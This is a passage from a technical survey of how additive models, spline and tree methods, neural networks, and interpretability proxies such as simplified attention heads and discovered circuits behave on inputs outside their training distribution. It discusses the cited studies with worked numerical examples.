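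Dong and Ma's main theorem covers any new relationship between the inputs. If every pair of inputs is jointly Gaussian in training and each input's own distribution stays the same, the mean squared difference between two additive functions grows by a factor of at most d/λ_min, where d is the number of inputs. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 2/0.1 = 20, twice the factor for a shift to independence. For 20 inputs with pairwise correlations of 0.5, the limit is 20/0.5 = 40.

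Dong and Ma's motivating example is a model that predicts lightning storms, trained in cities on the west coast of the United States and then used in the east. Temperature and rainfall cover similar ranges on both coasts, but the rainy season coincides with the winter cold more closely in the west than in the east. A GAM seems well suited to this if temperature and rainfall contribute separately to the chance of a storm. Dong and Ma's assumptions are, as they say, "stylized", since rainfall isn't Gaussian and its distribution is unlikely to be exactly the same on both coasts.

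They also prove a version with two groups of inputs, in which inputs may interact freely within a group but not across groups. For standardized Gaussian inputs, the factor is then 2/λ_min. This version requires the joint distribution within each group to stay fixed, whereas the main theorem requires this only of each single input's distribution. The proof doesn't extend to three or more groups.

A model must be restricted in some way to carry over to new inputs. Dong and Ma show that two-layer networks can agree on all the training data and still differ by any amount on inputs some distance away. They also ran a simulation in which the true function was a random additive function of two groups of inputs, and compared an additive model made of two networks with a single unrestricted network. The additive model's error rose from 0.00100 in training to 0.00118 after the shift, while the unrestricted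 network's rose from 0.00105 to 0.01235. This supports the theory when the true function is additive, but it doesn't show how often real problems are additive.

### A simple part and a complicated part

If the distributions of single inputs change as well, a change in one input's distribution may do more damage than a change in another's. Simchowitz and colleagues study a true function of the form a(x) + b(y), where a comes from a simple family of functions and b from a more complicated one. For instance, a might be a straight line and b a neural network applied to an image. The fitted functions are written â and b̂.

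When x and y are correlated, fitting can move part of a into b̂ or the reverse. Let β(y) be the average of â(x) − a(x) among training inputs with a given y, so that β is the part of the error in â that y can account for. The total error is then s + t, where

s = â(x) − a(x) − β(y) and t = b̂(y) − b(y) + β(y).

At every value of y, s averages to zero in training. This makes s and t uncorrelated, so the training risk R, meaning the mean squared error apart from noise in the outcomes, is the mean square of s plus the mean square of t. After a shift they may be correlated, but (s + t)² is never more than 2s² + 2t². Because s depends on both x and y, its mean square can grow by as much as the joint density ratio, ν_xy. But t depends only on y, so its mean square can grow only by ν_y, the density ratio for y alone. With R_s for the mean square of s in training, this gives

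new risk ≤ 2(ν_xy · R_s + ν_y · R).

Suppose the joint ratio is 100, the ratio for y alone is 2, the simple part's risk R_s is 0.0001 and the total risk R is 0.01. The bound is then 2(100 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.01) = 0.06, while the standard bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1.0.

The improvement depends on R_s being much smaller than R. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it is under certain conditions, because a simple function fitted alongside a complicated one is learned almost as quickly as it would be alone. The complicated part adds only about the square of its error, so an error of 0.01 would add about 0.0001. The conditions include that the true function is additive and that the family for b is rich enough to absorb β. The basic bound also needs a finite joint ratio, but a refined version doesn't if a is linear.

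Their experiments test a broader hypothesis, that models of all kinds cope better with shifts in simpler features. They call a feature simpler if a model makes smaller errors on new examples from the same distribution when its task involves that feature. In a regression on artificial data, the error grew less when the distribution of the simpler input shifted. The results went the same way in several other settings:

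- Classifiers that told waterbirds from landbirds lost less accuracy when the proportions of land and water backgrounds changed than when the proportions of bird types did.
- In photographs of celebrities, models that combined two attributes coped better with a change in the share of bald people than in the share of people with big lips.
- A simulated robot arm that pushed objects failed less often when the objects' masses became more variable than when the damping of its own joints did.

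This is decent evidence for the hypothesis but weak evidence for the explanation behind the theorem. In the artificial data, x and y were sampled independently, so there was no correlation to move part of a into b̂, which is the problem the proof addresses. One of the celebrity tasks was to say whether exactly one of two attributes was present. In that task, the effect of each attribute reverses depending on the other, which no additive function of the two can represent. Something other than additivity must explain that result, though it could be a related effect.

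### Recombining objects in pictures

The discussion so far has taken the inputs as given, but a network that generates images has to learn suitable inputs, and additivity can help with that too. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to compress pictures of two colored balls into a few numbers and then redraw the pictures from them. The part that redraws the picture is the decoder, and an additive decoder draws a separate image from each block of numbers and adds the images together.

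In one experiment by Lachapelle and colleagues, two balls could only move up and down. The training pictures never showed both balls in the upper half, though each appeared there while the other was low. The familiar height pairs therefore formed a square with one quarter missing. Unlike an ordinary decoder, the additive decoder could draw both balls high. The researchers also scored how closely each learned number tracked the height of one ball, with 100 as a perfect match. The additive decoder scored 91.5 on familiar pictures and 89.5 on the new combinations, compared with 70.6 and 73.7 for the ordinary decoder.

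Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each block of numbers controls one object and the learned decoder draws the correct picture for every combination of familiar object positions. They call this ability to draw new combinations Cartesian-product extrapolation. The true and learned decoders must both be additive, the learned decoder must reproduce the training pictures perfectly, and some technical conditions must hold. One of these is that the familiar combinations form a connected region. Otherwise a number that stands for the left ball in one region could stand for the right ball in another. The scores did fall in an experiment with a disconnected region. Another condition is that the true decoder is sufficiently nonlinear, since with a linear one the numbers for the two balls could be mixed together without making the reconstructed pictures less accurate.

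The guarantee is that the model will draw what the true process would draw, but it applies only to additive processes. When one ball hides part of another, the picture is no longer a sum of two separate images. Lachapelle and colleagues excluded such pictures from the experiments in which the balls could move in two dimensions.

### When inputs interact

All these guarantees require the error to be additive, or nearly so. If the error is the gap between a GAM and the world, the world has to be additive as well. Šola and colleagues tested this on drug combinations and on the settings used to train neural networks. The training data varied one drug or setting at a time and the test data varied several, so an additive model's predictions followed entirely from the single effects. They compared a GAM with neural networks as its shape functions, an ordinary network, and their own model, which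 adds an interaction term to a GAM. These are some of the mean squared errors on the new combinations:

| Data | GAM | Ordinary network | GAM plus interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neil drug screen | 1.68 | 2.52 | 1.05 |
| ALMANAC drug screen | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Network settings, credit task | 2.26 | 4.08 | 1.66 |
| Network settings, blood donation task | 3.12 | 2.65 | 3.38 |

The GAM beat the ordinary network on both drug screens and on seven of the eight tasks that involved network settings. Each of those eight tasks had only 39 training observations, so some of the GAM's advantage may come from being harder to overfit. The interaction term helped considerably on the O'Neil data but worsened results on ALMANAC, and a researcher could not have predicted from the single-drug data whether it would help without making further assumptions.

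On measurements of the noise from airfoils, additivity did real harm. With the largest training set, about a quarter of the data, the GAM's error was 11.4, against 2.5 for the ordinary network. (The training data here were cases where at most one input was far from its usual value, and the split did not guarantee that every test value was within the training range.)

Whether inputs interact also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose all cells survive without treatment, 50% survive one drug and 40% survive another. Adding the two effects gives a survival rate of 100% − 50% − 60% = −10% for the combination, which is impossible. If the drugs act independently, the survival rates should be multiplied, which gives 20%. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and Lachapelle and colleagues note that their results still hold if the outputs are a known, invertible transformation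 of an additive function. But someone has to choose the transformation, and the single-drug results can't settle the choice because they fit the additive and multiplicative models equally well.

The condition matters just as much when the error is the gap between an explanation and a model. If the model is a GAM, its shape functions describe it completely, and the theorems are only needed to compare it with the world. If someone fits a GAM to an opaque model known to be additive, the theorems limit how unfaithful the GAM can become after a joint shift. They do not set this limit for a GAM that summarizes a network with interactions, because the error then includes the interactions that the GAM leaves out.

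A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let the model be f = x₁x₂, where both inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best additive explanation is

g = 0.9 + 0.497(x₁² − 1) + 0.497(x₂² − 1).

The additive explanation accounts for 98.9% of the variance in the model's output, with a mean squared error of 0.020. If the inputs become independent, the error rises to 2.8, about 140 times as much, whereas the bound for additive errors would have allowed a factor of 10. The explanation is then much worse than always guessing zero, which would have an error of 1. The effect of each input depends entirely on the sign of the other, but the explanation's two graphs would lead a reader to conclude that large values of either input raise the output.

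Dong and Ma do allow for small interactions. Let τ be the growth factor for additive functions, and suppose that some additive function matches the target to within a mean squared error of ε, averaged over an equal mixture of old and new inputs. Then the error of any additive function after the shift is at most

(8τ + 4)ε + 4τ · (training error).

At τ = 20 this is 164ε plus 80 times the training error. But ε also covers the new inputs, so a good additive fit to the training data doesn't ensure that ε is small, as the product example shows. One needs separate grounds for thinking the model is nearly additive on the new combinations.

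When the target is a model that anyone can run, there is a direct test. For an additive function, the outputs at the four corners of a rectangle satisfy the equation for the missing cell. The model with the extra term 5·max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) fails it:

f(3, 0) − f(1, 0) − f(3, 2) + f(1, 2) = 13 − 1 − 5 + 3 = 10.

For smooth functions, the equivalent test is whether the mixed second derivatives are zero. Lachapelle and colleagues show that this condition amounts to additivity. Either test has to cover the new combinations, since this model passes both throughout its training data. Trying many rectangles can reveal an interaction but can't rule one out. Engineers can rule interactions out by giving each input its own small network and combining the outputs only by addition, as in the GAMs that Šola and colleagues tested.

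## What happens when an input leaves its observed range?

In an additive model, known outputs can determine the output for a new combination of values only if each value occurred somewhere in training. If no patient in the data was older than 90, no sum or difference of observed outputs gives the value of the age shape function at 105. The model will still give a score for a patient of 105, because the fitting method has a built-in rule for extending the curve beyond the data. Users seldom choose that rule, and many don't know what it is.

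### One curve, several continuations

Suppose y = x², the training data covers x from 0 to 1, and several methods learn the curve perfectly on that interval. At x = 3, the true value is 9.

Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each of which splits the input at thresholds and outputs a constant between them. The thresholds all lie between observed values, so the model predicts 1 for every input above 1, as it does at x = 1. A spline joins polynomial pieces smoothly, and one common rule extends the last piece along its tangent. The slope of x² at 1 is 2, so this spline predicts 1 + 2·(3 − 1) = 5 at x = 3. A quadratic polynomial predicts the correct value, 9, but only because the chosen family happens to include x².

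In some models, even the curve fitted within the observed range doesn't determine the predictions outside it. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) combine splines that hold their end value beyond the range with a linear term w·x that continues to change. Within the range, the splines can cancel any change in w, so every w fits x² equally well. At x = 3, however, the prediction is 1 + 2w, which is 1 if w = 0 and 9 if w = 4. Only the penalties on large weights, meant to prevent overfitting, favor one value of w over another.

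If we extend each model's graph by that model's own rule, the graph still describes the model exactly. Its infidelity is zero at x = 3, and the errors of 8 and 4 are the models' own prediction errors. An explanation produced by a different method can diverge from the model. For example, a spline GAM fitted to boosted trees could match them perfectly on [0, 1] and then predict 5 at x = 3, where the trees output 1. Running the trees once at x = 3 would reveal the mismatch. A printed graph that stops at x = 1 is also risky, because most readers would probably continue the curve upward by eye.

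### ReLU networks straighten out

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), as their nonlinear step. A ReLU network is a piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces, so an input that moves far enough in a straight line enters a last piece, where the output changes at a constant rate.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove how quickly this happens for two-layer networks. At a distance t from the origin in a direction v, the slope of the network's output along v differs from a fixed number β_v by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes that the network is extremely wide and that its weights barely move during training, which makes training equivalent to a regression on fixed features (the "neural tangent kernel" regime). Practical networks often leave this regime, but the argument about a last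 piece still applies to them.

The error of a ReLU network trained on x² must therefore keep growing as inputs move further outside the training range. Xu and colleagues also prove that if the true function is linear and the training data include points in every direction from the origin, the network approaches the true function everywhere as the number of examples grows. The data must cover every direction because a network can have one slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones. Engineers can sometimes make the true function linear by transforming the inputs. If they supplied x² as an input here, the network would only need to learn a straight line.

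Even when a network extrapolates in a straight line, the slope can be wrong. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, trained networks to predict one air pollutant from another, using only the quarter of the data with the lowest values of the predictor. They used three to nine layers, with ten random starts for each depth. The networks agreed well on the training data, but their predictions diverged above the training range, more so as layers were added. An explanation may describe one of these networks perfectly at high pollution levels and be badly wrong about the same network retrained from a different random start.

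### Smooth curves against trees

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested whether a smooth model predicts better than boosted trees on unfamiliar inputs. Their model was a GA2M, a GAM that also has a term for each pair of inputs, and they compared it under shift only with LightGBM, a widely used boosted-tree program. They took regression datasets with purely numerical inputs and cut a compact region out of the middle of each. An evolutionary search moved the region around until a simpler model, trained on the rest of the data, made poor predictions inside it. They then trained the GA2M and LightGBM on the data outside the region and tested them on the data inside it.

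Each region lay within the cloud of data, so the experiment measured how well the models interpolate across a gap, not how they handle out-of-range inputs. The scores below are R², the share of variance accounted for, which is negative when a model does worse than always guessing the average.

| Dataset | GA2M, ordinary test | GA2M, gap | LightGBM, ordinary test | LightGBM, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
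| Stock | 0.985 | 0.802 | 0.980 | 0.450 |
| Concrete strength | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.909 | 0.478 |
| Treasury | 0.995 | 0.904 | 0.992 | −0.275 |
| Bias correction | 0.924 | 0.111 | 0.933 | 0.748 |
| CPU activity | 0.985 | −111.1 | 0.984 | −5.7 |

In the main comparison, the GA2M's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of 22 datasets. The average difference was 0.247, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048 to 0.488. Two datasets, treasury and laptop prices, account for more than 60% of that advantage, and the median difference is only about 0.12.

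The choice of datasets matters even more. Dimitriadis and colleagues had gaps for 40 datasets but excluded, among others, those on which both models scored below zero. This removed the CPU activity data in the table and a smaller version of it on which the GA2M scored −232 and LightGBM −5.5. Adding these two back would turn the GA2M's average advantage of 0.247 into a deficit of about 13.6. An average of R² values is a poor summary when some are this extreme, but anyone relying on the model would want to know about such failures.

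The GA2M usually degraded less than boosted trees, but it occasionally failed far worse. This is roughly what one would expect, because a spline can cross a gap smoothly but can also swing up or down where there are no data to constrain it. Dimitriadis and colleagues show fitted surfaces with sharp features in empty regions, though they set the weight of their roughness penalty to zero, which probably contributed. Trees rarely predict values far outside the outcomes they were trained on, which limits their errors. The experiment included no smooth model without the additive structure, so it can't separate the benefit of additivity from the benefit of smoothness.

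### Bounds from the slopes already seen

A more cautious method returns a range of values and states the assumption behind it. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that the function's derivatives of some chosen order are never more extreme outside the support than they are on it. Take one input and the first derivative, and let m and M be the smallest and largest slopes on the support. Then each observed point x₀ below x gives

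f(x₀) + m·(x − x₀) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + M·(x − x₀),

and the method keeps the tightest limits that any x₀ provides.

For x² on [0, 1], the slopes run from 0 to 2. The tightest limits come from x₀ = 1 and place f(3) between 1, which the boosted trees predict, and 5, which the tangent predicts. The true value, 9, lies outside these limits because the slope of x² keeps rising, reaching 6 at x = 3. If we instead make the assumption about the second derivative, which is always 2, both limits equal 1 + 2·2 + ½·2·2² = 9. We can't determine from the data on [0, 1] which order of derivative to choose.

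The interval widens with distance from the support and with the range of slopes on it. At a distance h past the edge, the first-order interval is at most (M − m)·h wide, while the second-order interval can widen with the square of h. If the second derivative ranged from 1 to 3, the second-order interval could be 4 wide at a distance of 2 and 16 wide at a distance of 4. Higher derivatives are harder to estimate from noisy data. Pfister and Bühlmann's software uses only first derivatives when there are several inputs.

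One advantage of these bounds is that an input the function ignores adds no width, however far it moves. Pfister and Bühlmann divide the width by the size of the noise to get a warning score. In simulations designed to satisfy their assumption, they ranked test points from safest to riskiest. Errors rose sharply after about half of the points when they ranked by distance to the nearest training point, but only after about three quarters when they ranked by the warning score.

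They also tested the method on real data, predicting the mass of a tree's leaves from its crown area and the age of abalone from their physical measurements. They sorted the trees by crown area and the abalone by shell length, held out one eighth of each dataset at a time, and computed intervals meant to contain 80% of outcomes. Standard intervals contained too few outcomes in some held-out parts. The adjusted intervals avoided this, though they were sometimes wider than necessary. Only the first and last eighths tested values beyond the training range, since the others were gaps within it.

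Pfister and Bühlmann call their condition "uncheckable", and it is uncheckable for trees and abalone. For a trained network, anyone can at least try to refute it by computing the network's slope at x = 3 and checking whether it exceeds the slopes on the support.

A Lipschitz bound needs only one number, a limit λ on how fast the function can rise or fall. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* uses such bounds to decide when a new policy is safe to adopt. With λ = 2, the largest slope in the data, the bound for x² at x = 3 runs from −3 to 5. It is wider than Pfister and Bühlmann's because it allows the curve to turn downward. Knowing that the function is monotone would raise the lower limit to 1. The interval contains the true value, 9, only if λ is at least 4.

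In an additive model we can apply the bound to one input at a time. Suppose the data determine each shape function on its observed range, and let λⱼ limit the slope of the function for input j. If input j lies a distance dⱼ outside its range, its contribution can differ from the contribution at the edge by at most λⱼdⱼ. The whole output is therefore uncertain by at most

λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λ_d d_d

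in either direction. Inputs within their own ranges add nothing, even if the combination is new. If a risk score changes by at most 0.2 points per year of age, a patient of 105 adds an uncertainty of 3 points when the oldest patient in the data was 90. A blood pressure 20 units above the observed range, at 0.05 points per unit, would add one more.

The hard part is choosing λ. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* applies its method to a flag that warns judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, that an arrestee may commit a new violent crime. Arrestees receive up to 6 points, and the flag appears at 4 or more, so nobody has observed the flag's effect on arrestees with fewer points. The paper sets λ to three times the largest difference between the estimated effects at neighboring scores. This gives λ = 1.3 per point for the effect of the flag, mostly because of one jump between 5 and 6 points.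 An effect on a probability must lie between −1 and 1, so the bound gives essentially no information even one point away. The same rule gives λ = 0.047 and a much narrower range for what would happen to high-scoring arrestees without the flag. The rule is a reasonable heuristic, but it assumes that we can tell from the observed scores how abruptly the effect can change elsewhere.

### Noise that reaches past the edge

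Shen and Meinshausen found a way to use the noise in the data to learn about the region beyond the observed range. Regression usually assumes that Y = g(X) + η, where the noise η is added to the output of the curve g. They assume instead that Y = g(X + η), where the noise is added to the input before g is applied. For example, a patient's recorded dose might differ from the dose that the body absorbs.

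Suppose the outcome is g(x + noise), where g(z) = z² for positive z, the noise is symmetric and runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and the largest recorded x is 1. Some cases recorded at x = 1 then have an actual input of 1.5 and an outcome of 2.25. To interpret them correctly, we need to know how far the noise reaches, which we can work out from data within the range. The largest outcome at x = 0.5 is g(1), which is also the median outcome at x = 1. Because g is increasing, equal outcomes imply equal inputs, so the most the noise can add is 0.5. The largest outcome at x = 1 is therefore g(1.5).

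Using this information requires the whole distribution of outcomes at each x. Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, trains a network to generate random outcomes Ŷ by minimizing

E|Y − Ŷ| − ½·E|Ŷ − Ŷ′|,

where Ŷ and Ŷ′ are independent draws for the same x. The first term alone would pull every draw toward the median, and the second rewards spread. With unlimited data, they prove, engression recovers g up to the largest observed input plus the largest noise, which is 1.5 here. A regression that fits only the mean or the median discards this information, and among increasing functions it leaves the value just past the edge unlimited.

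More noise therefore lets engression extrapolate further, which is the reverse of noise's usual effect. But x = 3 would require noise of 2, and a finite dataset may contain few cases that extreme. Averages are also harder to predict than medians, because the average at x = 1.25 includes cases that behave like x = 1.75, where g is still unknown. If the noise is uniform and the slope of g is between 0 and L, this average is uncertain by about 0.03L, compared with 0.25L for ordinary least squares.

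The method stops working as intended if the noise is added to the output of g instead of its input, because the largest outcomes at x = 1 then carry no information about g(1.5). Shen and Meinshausen analyze this case for a quadratic function observed at only two values of x. Engression converges to the straight line through the two true values, which they consider a useful fallback. The data offer some evidence about where the noise enters, since noise in the input makes outcomes scatter more where the curve is steeper, but scatter can vary for other reasons. The proof also requires g to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing near the edge of the observed range.

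Šola and colleagues extended engression to interactions in 2026. With a single interaction term, their model is

Y = f₁(X₁) + … + f_p(X_p) + g(β·X + h(ε)),

where ε is random noise and β·X is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose researchers have tested each of two drugs alone at doses from 0 to 1, and both weights are 1. Without noise, the single-drug data show g only up to 1, but the mixture (1, 1) requires g(2). Noise that adds up to 1 closes the gap.

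This guarantee covers new combinations of doses within their tested ranges. Predicting the outcome for a dose above its range also requires the value of fⱼ at that dose, which the data don't determine because no noise enters fⱼ. Engression has a linear term in this position, so it assumes that the linear relationship continues beyond the range. The extension also fails if the interaction part doesn't rise or fall steadily with the noise, because the same outcome could then come from several inputs to g.

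None of this helps to explain a deterministic model, which has no noise to exploit.

### How much smoothness buys

A smooth function's values on the observed range do not determine its values outside it. For example, adding c·e^(−1/(x−1)) to x² only where x > 1 gives a function that has derivatives of every order everywhere and still equals x² on [0, 1]. At x = 3 it equals about 9 + 0.61c, which can be any number, depending on c.

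Holomorphic functions, which extend to complex inputs and have a derivative there, are far more rigid. Polynomials and exponentials are examples. If two functions are holomorphic on the same connected region and agree on an interval, however short, they agree on the whole region. Knowing the exact values of such a function throughout [0, 1] would therefore determine its value at x = 3.

Knowing a curve almost perfectly on the training range is much less useful for predicting its values outside that range than knowing it perfectly. The fifth Chebyshev polynomial, rescaled to [0, 1], stays between −1 and 1 on that interval but equals 47,525 at x = 3. Adding a thousandth of this polynomial to x² changes the curve by at most 0.001 on the training range, [0, 1], but by about 47.5 at x = 3.

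A limit on the function's size restores some control. Let h be the difference between two functions, and suppose it is at most ε on [0, 1]. Draw an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at 0 and 1 that crosses the real line at some b > 1, and suppose that h is holomorphic inside it and never larger than M there. The two-constants theorem of complex analysis then gives, for x between 1 and b,

|h(x)| ≤ ε^(1−ω)·M^ω, where ω = log r(x) / log r(b)

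and r(x) = (2x − 1) + √((2x − 1)² − 1). The exponent ω rises from 0 at the edge of the data to 1 at b, where the training data no longer help.

When b = 5 and M = 1, if the two functions agree to within 0.01 on [0, 1], they differ by at most 0.39 at x = 3. If they agree to within 0.000001, the bound falls to 0.058, so making the fit ten thousand times as accurate tightens the bound less than sevenfold.

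The assumptions are also strict, because they must hold throughout the ellipse, which includes complex inputs that no dataset contains. The function tanh(10(x − 0.5)), a steep S-shaped step of a kind that neural networks often use, is smooth for real inputs but becomes infinite at two complex points 0.157 away from x = 0.5. The largest ellipse that avoids these points crosses the real line at 1.024, so for a model that contains this step, the guarantee ends 0.024 past the edge of the data. ReLU networks, boosted trees and ordinary splines don't meet the assumptions, because they consist of separate pieces, and the shape of one piece doesn't determine the next.

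## Do simplified models and circuits predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs?

The guarantees so far rest on assumptions about a function's shape, such as additivity or a limit on its slope, and there is rarely a proof that a large neural network satisfies one. Researchers can instead try to find out how a network computes its output. If they succeed, they could work through the same procedure to predict its output on an unfamiliar input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) names prediction as one aim of this field, mechanistic interpretability, but lists generalizability and the fidelity of proxies among its open problems.

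*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into a "where" and a "what". The "where" is a circuit, a subset of the network's components that produces the behavior. The "what" is the algorithm those components carry out. In a network that recognizes rectangles, for instance, some components might detect edges, others might detect right angles, and another might check that there are four right angles.

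Researchers can test both simplified models and circuits because each gives them a proxy model g that they can run. They build g either by simplifying one component and leaving the rest of the network unchanged, or by switching off everything outside the circuit. They can then compare g's outputs with those of the original model f on any input.

### How a transformer matches brackets

Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and keeps a vector of numbers for each position. Each layer updates the vectors in two steps. First, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. Then a small feedforward network, or MLP, processes each position separately.

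To decide where to copy from, a head computes a query vector q for the current position and a key vector k for every position it can look at. The weight on position j is

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ),

so positions whose keys match the query get most of the weight.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The depth at any point is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. For example, after `([]{}`, the depth is 1 and the most recent opening bracket at that depth is the round one, so if the next bracket is a closing one, it must be round.

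The models had two layers with one attention head each. The first head attended broadly to the whole sequence, which is enough to work out the depth. The second attended mostly to the opening bracket that had to be closed next. This resembles an algorithm that other researchers had written by hand for transformers.

After training on 200,000 sequences, the models predicted distant closing brackets perfectly when the pattern of opening and closing was familiar, and almost perfectly when it was new. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, their accuracy was about 75%.

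### What the simplified heads missed

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second head. They collected its 32-dimensional keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences. In one version they used singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions that account for most of the vectors' size, and kept only the first few. In another they sorted the vectors into clusters and replaced each one with its cluster's center.

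The simplified model with only four dimensions made the same prediction as the original almost every time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from those of the original, which was still almost perfect. Clustering had the same weakness. Even an eight-dimensional version did poorly on some deeper sequences, at depths 11 and 12, that the original got right.

The simplified heads tended to pick a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. A bracket and its partner always have an even number of characters between them, so tracking whether a depth is odd or even helps the model. This feature was prominent in the keys and queries. The simplification blurred the finer differences between depths, which were less prominent.

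An invented example shows how this can go unnoticed. Suppose the correct bracket is at an odd depth. A strong direction adds 20 to the score of every bracket at an odd depth and subtracts 20 from the score of every bracket at an even depth, while a weak direction adds 2 to the score of the correct bracket alone. If all the other brackets are at even depths, the head puts essentially all its weight on the correct bracket, with or without the weak direction. If one other bracket is at an odd depth, the full head gives the correct bracket e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%, of the weight, while a head without the weak direction splits the weight evenly between the two.

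Friedman and colleagues favor a similar explanation. SVD keeps the features that are strongest in the sample, whether or not they matter most to the output. A feature that is rare in training or hard to compute may be weak, yet the model may depend on it for unusual inputs. They think fitting the simplification to more varied data would help in some cases, but SVD could still drop a weak feature.

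An appendix to the paper shows that the simplified heads were already unfaithful on typical inputs from the training distribution. Friedman and colleagues drew fresh sequences from that distribution, and the results were nearly identical to those on the long sequences with new patterns. Almost all of the fresh sequences had new patterns too, because the number of possible patterns is enormous. The problem didn't show up on the test sequences with familiar patterns because those were short, none longer than 30 tokens. This part of the experiment therefore shows the risk of easy test sets more than the effect of distribution shift.

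The results on deeper nesting are better evidence about shift, and the clearest comes from a third simplification, hard attention. It puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, so it needs no data to fit. It matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it was right slightly more often. On that set, the original often gave the right bracket the highest weight but gave too much weight to other positions. In the invented example, ten competing brackets at odd depths would cut the right bracket's share from 88% to 42%, while hard attention would still give it 100%. The summary "this head finds the matching bracket" would therefore have been accurate for all the familiar sequences but would have overstated how well the head works on deeper ones.

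### From brackets to code

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models, with four layers of four heads, to predict the next character in Java functions nested up to three levels deep. They reduced one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same among the characters the original model had predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java.

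The loss was largest for closing brackets and for repeated words, such as a variable name from earlier in the function. Cutting one head from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement on repeated words to only 75% even in Java, and to as little as 61% in the unseen languages. This head seems to be part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies whatever came next. The losses were smaller for whitespace and reserved words, which a model can often predict from the characters just before them.

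Deeper nesting caused no discernible loss in Java, though it had caused trouble in the bracket sequences. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text also gives clues to the type of bracket, so the prediction depends less on any one attention head. The results were similarly mixed for models that translate commands such as "turn thrice" into actions. The simplified versions lost nothing when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and a little when the sequences were longer than in training. A simplified model can therefore still predict the original's behavior on unfamiliar inputs if the original doesn't need the missing features to handle them.

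All these models are tiny by current standards, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit at once might cause larger discrepancies.

### How researchers find a circuit

To look for a circuit, researchers draw the network as a graph. Each attention head and each MLP is a node, and an edge connects two nodes if the second reads the output of the first. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that remains a standard test case, has about 32,500 edges. (Some researchers use features from a sparse dictionary as the nodes instead.)

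They also choose a behavior. A common one is indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a book to" with "Mary" and not "John". Let x be such a sentence, x′ a corrupted copy that no longer points to the same answer, and Y the strength of the model's preference for the right name. The effect of an edge e is

S(e) = Y(x, with the signal along e taken from x′) − Y(x).

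A large drop means the edge carried information the model needed. ACDC, a widely used program, tests edges one by one and removes those whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once, then keep the edges with the largest estimated effects. The resulting circuit depends on the model, the example sentences, the corrupted copies and the threshold.

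Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much these choices matter for the gradient methods. Across sentences, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect in GPT-2 small was often about half its mean. When the effect was approximated with gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They then repeatedly searched for circuits on varied data, using GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared edges by the number of edges in at least one of them. This overlap averaged 0.56 when they resampled the same examples with replacement, 0.79 when they generated new examples, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. A resample leaves out about 37% of the original examples on average, which may explain why resampling gave the lowest overlap.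 The paraphrasing average excludes one of the three tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two.

Changing the method's settings had a greater effect. For one of the Llama models, two circuits for comparing years had 28 and 10 edges but shared only three (an overlap of 0.086). Each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs.

Many of the other circuits were poor. On indirect object identification, every circuit in the same comparison disagreed with the Llama model on at least 69% of inputs. The instability of such poor circuits is weak evidence about how stable a faithful circuit would be. The two circuits for comparing years are more informative, because they were about equally faithful but almost entirely different.

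### Several circuits for one behavior

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for such pairs by finding one circuit in GPT-2, then looking for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. For indirect object identification, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, even with everything outside the circuit set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, which Chen and colleagues call close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46.

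When Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them. Those 11 edges alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time, and three of them alone gave it 86.7% of the time. But those three do not appear to be essential. Removing any one of them from the full model lowered its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. When the researchers split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, they also found accurate circuits for each group that used none of the three.

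They give a theoretical reason to expect this. If an output is roughly a sum of contributions from individual edges, different sets of edges can produce nearly the same sum. Twenty edges have over a million subsets. If all their sums lie between 0 and 100, and differences below 1 don't change the answer, some group of about ten thousand subsets must give the same answer.

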